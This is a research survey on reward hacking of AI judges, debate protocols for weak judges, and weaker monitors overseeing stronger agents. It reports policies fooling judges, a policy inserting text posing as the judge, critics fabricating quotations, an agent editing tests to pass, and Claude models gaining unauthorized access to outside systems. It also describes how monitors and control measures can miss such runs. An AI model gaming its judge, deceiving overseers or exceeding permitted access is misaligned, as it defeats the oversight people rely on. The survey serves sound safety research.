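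Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

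A larger reward model may be harder to exploit because it judges better, or because it is further ahead of the policy in capability. If the lead matters, as Engels and colleagues' model of oversight suggests, a judge becomes less safe whenever the policy improves. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of different sizes and families.

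The policies solved grade-school word problems. The judges saw each problem and solution, without a reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of the right answers at the start, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

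For example, Qwen2.5 7B accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at the start of training and 54% late in training. This was a rise of 32 points out of a possible 78, so its fooled fraction was 0.41.

The table shows all 12 pairings, in order of the judge's AUC before training. The smaller policy started with an accuracy of 33% and the larger one with 61%:

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
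|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
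| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |

No pairing raised the policy's average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage, so there was no clear initial improvement like the one Gao and colleagues saw. Under the weaker judges, accuracy collapsed while approval rose. The short training, rather than the judges, may partly explain the lack of early improvement. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one gained only 2.2, which could have been chance.

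The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy added these up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the best judge in the study, accepted the answer.

The judge's AUC predicted fairly well how much the policy fooled it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy by subtracting the log-odds of the policy's accuracy from the log-odds of the judge's AUC. The correlation between this lead and the fooled fraction was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

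Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance also contradict the idea that a judge's lead over the policy decides the outcome. Qwen2.5 3B had a bigger lead over the smaller policy (2.40) than Qwen2.5 7B had over the larger one (1.49), so it should have stayed reliable at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 17 steps and settled at 0.82, compared with 45 steps and 0.41 for the 7B judge. In the second comparison, Qwen2.5 1.5B led the smaller policy by 1.76, while Qwen2.5 3B led the larger one by 0.99. The fooled fraction again reached 0.3 sooner for the judge with the bigger lead (14 steps compared with 23) and settled higher (0.98 compared with 0.65).

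Even so, the study could not formally separate the two explanations, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, so the lead and the AUC are hard to tell apart. The AUC also depends partly on the policy, because Wang measured it on that policy's answers.

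The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies. Eleven of the 12 pairings used a judge at least as large as the policy. The exception, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy it judged. It did about as badly as Qwen2.5 1.5B did with the same policy, but Qwen2.5 1.5B's fooled fraction of 0.97 left little room to do worse. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge was weaker than the policy, and weakening it further sped up the hacking. Both explanations predict this, since weakening the judge makes it worse at judging and also widens the gap between it and the policy.

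Judge size was a poor predictor of the fooled fraction across model families. With the same small policy, that fraction was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo 2 7B. Within each family, the larger judge did better. The results come from one kind of problem and two to four runs per pairing, and the judges had to answer without reasoning first.

Wang found that a judge's AUC was informative, while Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy was not. The results probably differ because Wang's policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, the same kind the AUC test contained, while the flaws Lyu and colleagues studied were so rare in ordinary answers that an accuracy test would hardly include them.

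### Why the most accurate judge can be a poor teacher

A judge must also give scores that the policy can learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this depends on reward variance, which is how widely the judge's scores vary across the policy's own answers. Accuracy depends only on whether the judge ranks answers correctly.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a problem:

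| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 30% | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Judge A ranks every pair correctly, while Judge B puts the poor answer above the fair one. But Judge B's scores are more spread out, with a reward variance of 0.095 compared with 0.0002 for Judge A. In the simplest form of training, the push on an answer is its share times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, this is 0.20 × (0.52 − 0.498) = 0.0044 with Judge A and 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.29) = 0.122 with Judge B. With the effects on all three answers included, true quality at first rises about 12 times as fast with Judge B.

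Stretching Judge A's whole scale may not help, because Judge A might already give scores near 0 to nonsense and near 1 to expert work, and this policy produces neither. For a policy that did produce expert work, Judge A could be the better judge to train against. Rescaling the scores within each group of answers, as GRPO does, would enlarge Judge A's small differences, along with any noise in them.

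Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. To test this, they squeezed together the scores of the reward model that defined the truth in their experiment, without changing the ranking. This version, with 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111, improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate models did, including one with 66% accuracy on the policy's answers and a variance of 0.630. Across the models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94, so accuracy still mattered.

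The less accurate models may lose their advantage in longer training, where true quality levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and can then fall. Reward variance also matters much less in best-of-n selection, where only the ranking counts and a perfectly accurate judge is always best.

Some of a reward model's mistakes can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated a policy whose best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at first, a policy trained with the true values settled on it for a long time. With a reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

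Other errors are harmless because the policy almost never gives the answers they affect, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, because it then requires those answers to be rarer at the start.

Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of which reward model would work best. Even then, accuracy's correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore can't rely on a leaderboard to choose a judge and has to test the judge with the policy it will train.

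### Scoring cautiously with several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can use several and distrust any high score that the others don't share. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average of several scores with two cautious rules. One takes the lowest score. The other discounts disagreement:

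score = average − λ × variance

The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Three models' scores | Average | Lowest | Discounted for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fools one model | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the three models' scores ranks the answer that fools one model above the sound answer. Both cautious rules correct this, but no rule catches the answer that fools all three models.

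Coste and colleagues trained policies against five small reward models and used a larger one as the gold standard. In best-of-n selection, combining the five improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the cautious rules for combining scores, the gold score didn't fall even when the policy wrote 12,500 answers per problem. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced over-optimization, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gains from training.

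A single reward model can also give cautious scores if it estimates its own uncertainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the score, and larger deductions led to better gold scores. In the same experiments, three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but two of them quickly degraded in reinforcement learning, so good best-of-n results don't guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable during training.

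Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles after training reward models on real human preferences. Coste and colleagues had started all the members of their ensembles from the same pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, at much greater expense. In one summarization test, a larger reward model rated the summary selected by a single reward model above the original policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that did not.

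Reward models in an ensemble shared errors even when they were pretrained separately. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of the answers were lists, and people showed no preference for them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. A third policy, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. The reward models gave similar scores in each case, so a penalty for disagreement did not discourage these changes.

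Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much error remains when judges' mistakes are correlated. If an ensemble picks the best of K answers by average score, and the judges' errors are no more extreme than a normal distribution allows, then on average it overrates its choice by at most:

√(2 × variance of the average error × log K)

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and K is 1,000. The limit is 3.7 points for one judge and 2.9 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't lower it below 2.6, while five independent judges would lower it to 1.7. The limit also assumes that the errors stay the same as the search goes on, but training can easily change them by moving the policy toward unfamiliar answers.

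Afrin and Shihab also proved that an error all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all three scored it 5 points too high. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact checker or a reliable human label.

Fresh labels can also repair a reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining it in k equal rounds on the policy's latest answers would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this prediction, and it depends on whether someone can still label the new answers correctly.

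## When does debate help a weaker judge?

A judge that can't find a mistake in an answer may still be able to confirm it when someone else points it out. Debate depends on this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two strong models to argue against each other before a weaker judge, and rewarding whichever one the judge picks. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

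### Settling the one disputed step

Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. A critic disputes this, so the proposer has to give a count for each half of the range. It claims four primes from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. The critic picks the second half, and the proposer has to split that too. Further splits narrow the dispute to the numbers 9 to 12, then to 9 and 10, and finally to 9 alone. The proposer now has to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge rejects this because 9 is 3 × 3.

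The judge has added a few small numbers and checked one number, without counting any primes. For a range up to about a billion, the same debate would take 30 splits. The proposer can choose which half to lie about each time, but if its total is wrong, its count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in ordinary language. One model writes a large change to a program, and another model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library of code that someone else wrote. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version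 the live system runs, without having to understand the whole change.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to ask how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let the judge be a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If it sees one answer and nothing else, it can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. In a debate, the first debater wins if it has an opening statement x₁ that leaves it with a good response to every reply x₂, and so on:

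there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The judge only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the final score.

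The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best statement, no matter how much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, and that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

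"AI Safety via Debate" also includes a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and it recognized 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine false digits. When the liar could switch digits during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. The players couldn't fake a pixel, and they searched through thousands of possible games before each move, so this test came much closer to the theorem's assumptions than a debate in words would.

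### When nobody can find the flaw

In the example with the primes, the critic always knew which half was wrong because it could count the primes itself. But when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In *Debate update*, they call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

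Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew when they wrote. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater still claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

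A judge might learn to distrust that trick. The physics arguments were harder to recognize, and Barnes and Christiano could construct them for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that would be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or relying on many false claims that nobody has challenged.

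If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the argument looks sound. But if the conclusion could be false only when at least 200 steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would expose a false argument about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to work, and they had no fix for other arguments.

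### What the theorems guarantee

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the proposer write out every step of its argument. In their simplest protocol, the critic then names one step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can check each step in turn, so it can find any error. They prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is.

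People don't always agree, so another version has the proposer predict what share of them would accept a step. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, it might predict that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if the actual share is close enough. The number of judgments is fixed, but taken literally, the protocol's constants require millions of them on the disputed step. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the work required grows than for estimating how much a real debate would need.

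The main limitation is the length of the full written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's computation is short, a version that humans could check can be far too long for the system to produce.

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore go back to exploring only part of the argument, but change the critic's job. Instead of having to find the flaw, the critic, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each supporting claim is true. The proposer, now called the prover, picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it got the direction right and loses that amount if not.

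Suppose the prover divides a false conclusion into four claims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 75% is too low, it gains 25 points in three cases out of four and loses 75 points in the fourth:

0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0

Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover nothing on average, and the only substantial reward left depends on whether its original answer was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find suitable probabilities with limited extra computation. Their bound on that computation grows quickly with the number of claims the prover makes at once. For q claims it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four claims and over a billion for ten.

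An honest prover can also be sure of winning, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favorable findings would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a proof where all 100 steps must be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion almost worthless.

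An honest prover with only an unstable argument loses, even if its conclusion is true and it could defend every claim, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

These guarantees assume that training produces debaters that play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the prover-estimator protocol with trained language models, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. The incentives failed even though the researchers had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

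### Early experiments with hidden evidence

In most early experiments, the debaters had material that the judge lacked. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which two debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show verified quotations from it to a judge who had not. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found clear gains from debate in this setting, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak gains or none when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Some of the early success therefore came from supplying missing evidence, which can help any judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provided the first evidence that training the debaters could make judges more accurate, after a 2023 attempt had not shown a significant improvement.

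### Does a critic help when the judge can see everything?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested debate with judges less capable than the models they judged. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, which has no critic. The gap in ability could be large. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it judged, solved 62.5%.

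The researchers used macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognizing right solutions and the F1 score for recognizing wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains, for the larger Qwen pairing, fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated the results in June with three pairings on mathematics problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 in all eight:

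| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
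| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer argue its case. That is a low bar in mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it read only the solution. Debate mostly undid the harm of one-sided persuasion there. Debate clearly beat reading the solution alone in the three original successes, and it did so by 5 points for the larger Qwen pairing in mathematics.

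Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the three original successes, where judges reached the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant to the programming tests did not close the gap, so extra argument from the proposer's side didn't explain the benefit of a critic either.

Debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the three original successes, it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points and left false alarms roughly unchanged. This is useful for a training reward because accepting a wrong solution trains the policy to repeat it.

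### A better critic and a judge that checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for these gains. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Every model in the study could judge solutions better than it could produce them, so that ability alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

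The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. The researchers read samples of the verdicts and looked for the judge's own working in the correct ones. In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairings checked the work in at least 91% of the sampled correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it tended to summarize both sides. The rate for the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate.

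The five pairings can't show which condition matters, because the same two pairings failed both. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so a general threshold of ability would explain the results just as well.

It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. After seeing the critic's opinion, they scored within 3 points of the critic, as they would have if they had simply adopted that opinion. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because the problems the critic gets wrong tend to be harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to work through the problem themselves.

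If so, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. A separate judge is worth having when the critic might mislead it, but in these tests the critic was free to agree and wasn't trained to win. One commenter on the update fairly objected that this was a grader with extra steps rather than an adversarial debate. The experiments show that a second opinion from a stronger model can improve a weak judge's verdicts, but they don't show what happens when that model is trying to win.

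### Training against a judge with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

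In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the vote. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A further run used the true answers as the reward, to show roughly how much the policy could learn:

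| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The drop in accuracy after the peak probably matters more, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

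The researchers measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. This correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The baseline policy learned to add comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to add comments posing as the judge or an opponent, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

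Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, but the difference is small and based on three baseline runs and four debate runs.

The critic behaved less well. The researchers told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution losing. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end, and learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic's proper role to that of a defense attorney, who argues a case whatever the facts. The developer discards the critique after training and keeps only the policy's ability to write solutions, so a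 dishonest critique does no harm if it still leads to better solutions.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. A critic still helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With that reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same policy accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply.

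This qualifies the earlier result on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics that could agree with a solution, and a reply to an honest critique may add little. A critic rewarded for winning gives the proposer more to correct. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed when it saw no reply. The proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations against the critic, but its replies brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

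### Why the critics needed word limits

In early runs with no length limit, the judge favored longer arguments, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, probably because good and bad solutions earned almost the same reward. The critic also has a natural advantage because it reads the solution before attacking it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

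Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this. The critic received a small penalty for exceeding the limit but could reason privately at any length. However, some real errors are hard to explain in 150 words, so the limit may rule out the critiques that a weak judge most needs. The researchers expect debate training to produce players that hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

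Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the proposer's solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

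The solutions improved while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects 90% of correct solutions, but a correct one receives five times the average reward of a wrong one, so the policy can keep learning. A developer who wants to use the judge's verdicts directly, for instance to decide which solutions to release, would still have a serious problem.

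*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used a policy that had nearly mastered its problems before training, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. But the DeepMind researchers saw the same kind of exploitation when they left out the word limits, so both studies found that critics exploit a weak judge when they can.

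It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Fixed critics did no better than the baseline in DeepMind's preliminary runs. However, Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work the same paper summarizes, imitated training by selecting the best of many answers. They found that having a critic helped but optimizing it added little.

### From checkable problems to other work

In these experiments, a judge's ability to check a specific claim mattered more than its general ability to solve problems. The weakened DeepMind judge could hardly solve anything, but it remained useful when both sides could speak. For that, it needed to be able to check claims such as whether the critic's quotation appeared in the solution. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming problems but gained nothing from a critic on them, possibly because it rarely checked the critic's claims.

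A judge also has to ignore length, emphasis and confidence without ignoring good arguments. The word limits partly protected the judge from these influences. Another DeepMind experiment suggests that doing both is hard. The researchers trained critics with access to the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. In either case, a critic that could identify a wrong solution could still fail to convince the judge.

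All of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, where facts can settle a dispute. A debate about whether a research plan is worth funding may come down to taste or to weighing many weak considerations. Persuasive language could mislead the judge more there, because no calculation exposes it. But in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory, debate works better for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than for long chains in which every step must hold. Scientific and legal conclusions often rest on separate pieces of evidence, so they might suit that kind of debate better than a delicate proof would, provided that people can judge the individual pieces.

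The mathematics test was also harder for the judge than it needed to be. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, a judge that found a flawed step still had to decide whether the answer was right, which could mean solving the problem itself. If the test had rewarded sound reasoning, the judge could have stopped once it found a flaw.

Debate also gives no protection if the two models collude instead of competing. DeepMind's researchers expect it to work when training starts with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and they warn against relying on it to control models that might be. For tasks without true answers, they suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. That would reveal the weak judge's mistakes, except those the stronger judge also makes.

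## Can a weaker monitor watch a stronger agent at work?

Unlike a debate judge, a monitor watching an agent usually has no critic to point out where a solution goes wrong, but it can often read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes down before it acts. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent writes that the bug is hard to find and that changing the tests would be quicker, then edits the test file. A monitor that saw only the edit might mistake it for a legitimate correction, but one that also read the reasoning could flag the edit even if it couldn't fix the program itself.

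### From action to alert

A typical monitor is a language model that receives the agent's task, the commands the agent ran, their results and, where available, the agent's reasoning. It scores how suspicious each action or the whole run is. Scores above a cutoff raise an alert, and a stronger model or a person reviews the run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the agent has acted, from blocking measures such as classifiers that can stop an action. A blocking monitor has to be fast because the agent waits for it at every step. An asynchronous monitor can be slower, but its alert may come after the harm is done.

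Even when a monitor raises an alert quickly, people still need to act on it quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Why use a weaker monitor?

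Agents produce too much text for the best model to read all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed only those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

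The same arrangement works for routine monitoring. Suppose 100 of a million runs are bad. A cheap monitor flags 95 of the bad runs and 2% of the good ones, so a stronger monitor reads about 20,100 runs instead of a million. If the stronger monitor flags 80% of the bad runs it reads and 1% of the good ones, people receive 76 real alerts and about 200 false ones. Used alone at the same rates, the stronger monitor would catch 80 bad runs but raise about 10,000 false alerts. In practice the reduction in false alerts would be smaller, because the two monitors often flag the same good runs.

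The stronger monitor can't recover the five bad runs that the weaker one missed. Something similar happened in Anthropic's first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent missed some, including one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident only in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims.

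Small models also tend to respond faster, which matters most for a monitor that blocks actions. A developer may also trust an older, weaker model's motives more than a new one's, for the same reasons that motivate bootstrapping.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence that a weaker monitor can work. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch a more capable reasoning model of the o3-mini class for reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o was an effective monitor, and it could be far more effective when it read the agent's reasoning than when it read only the agent's inputs and actions.

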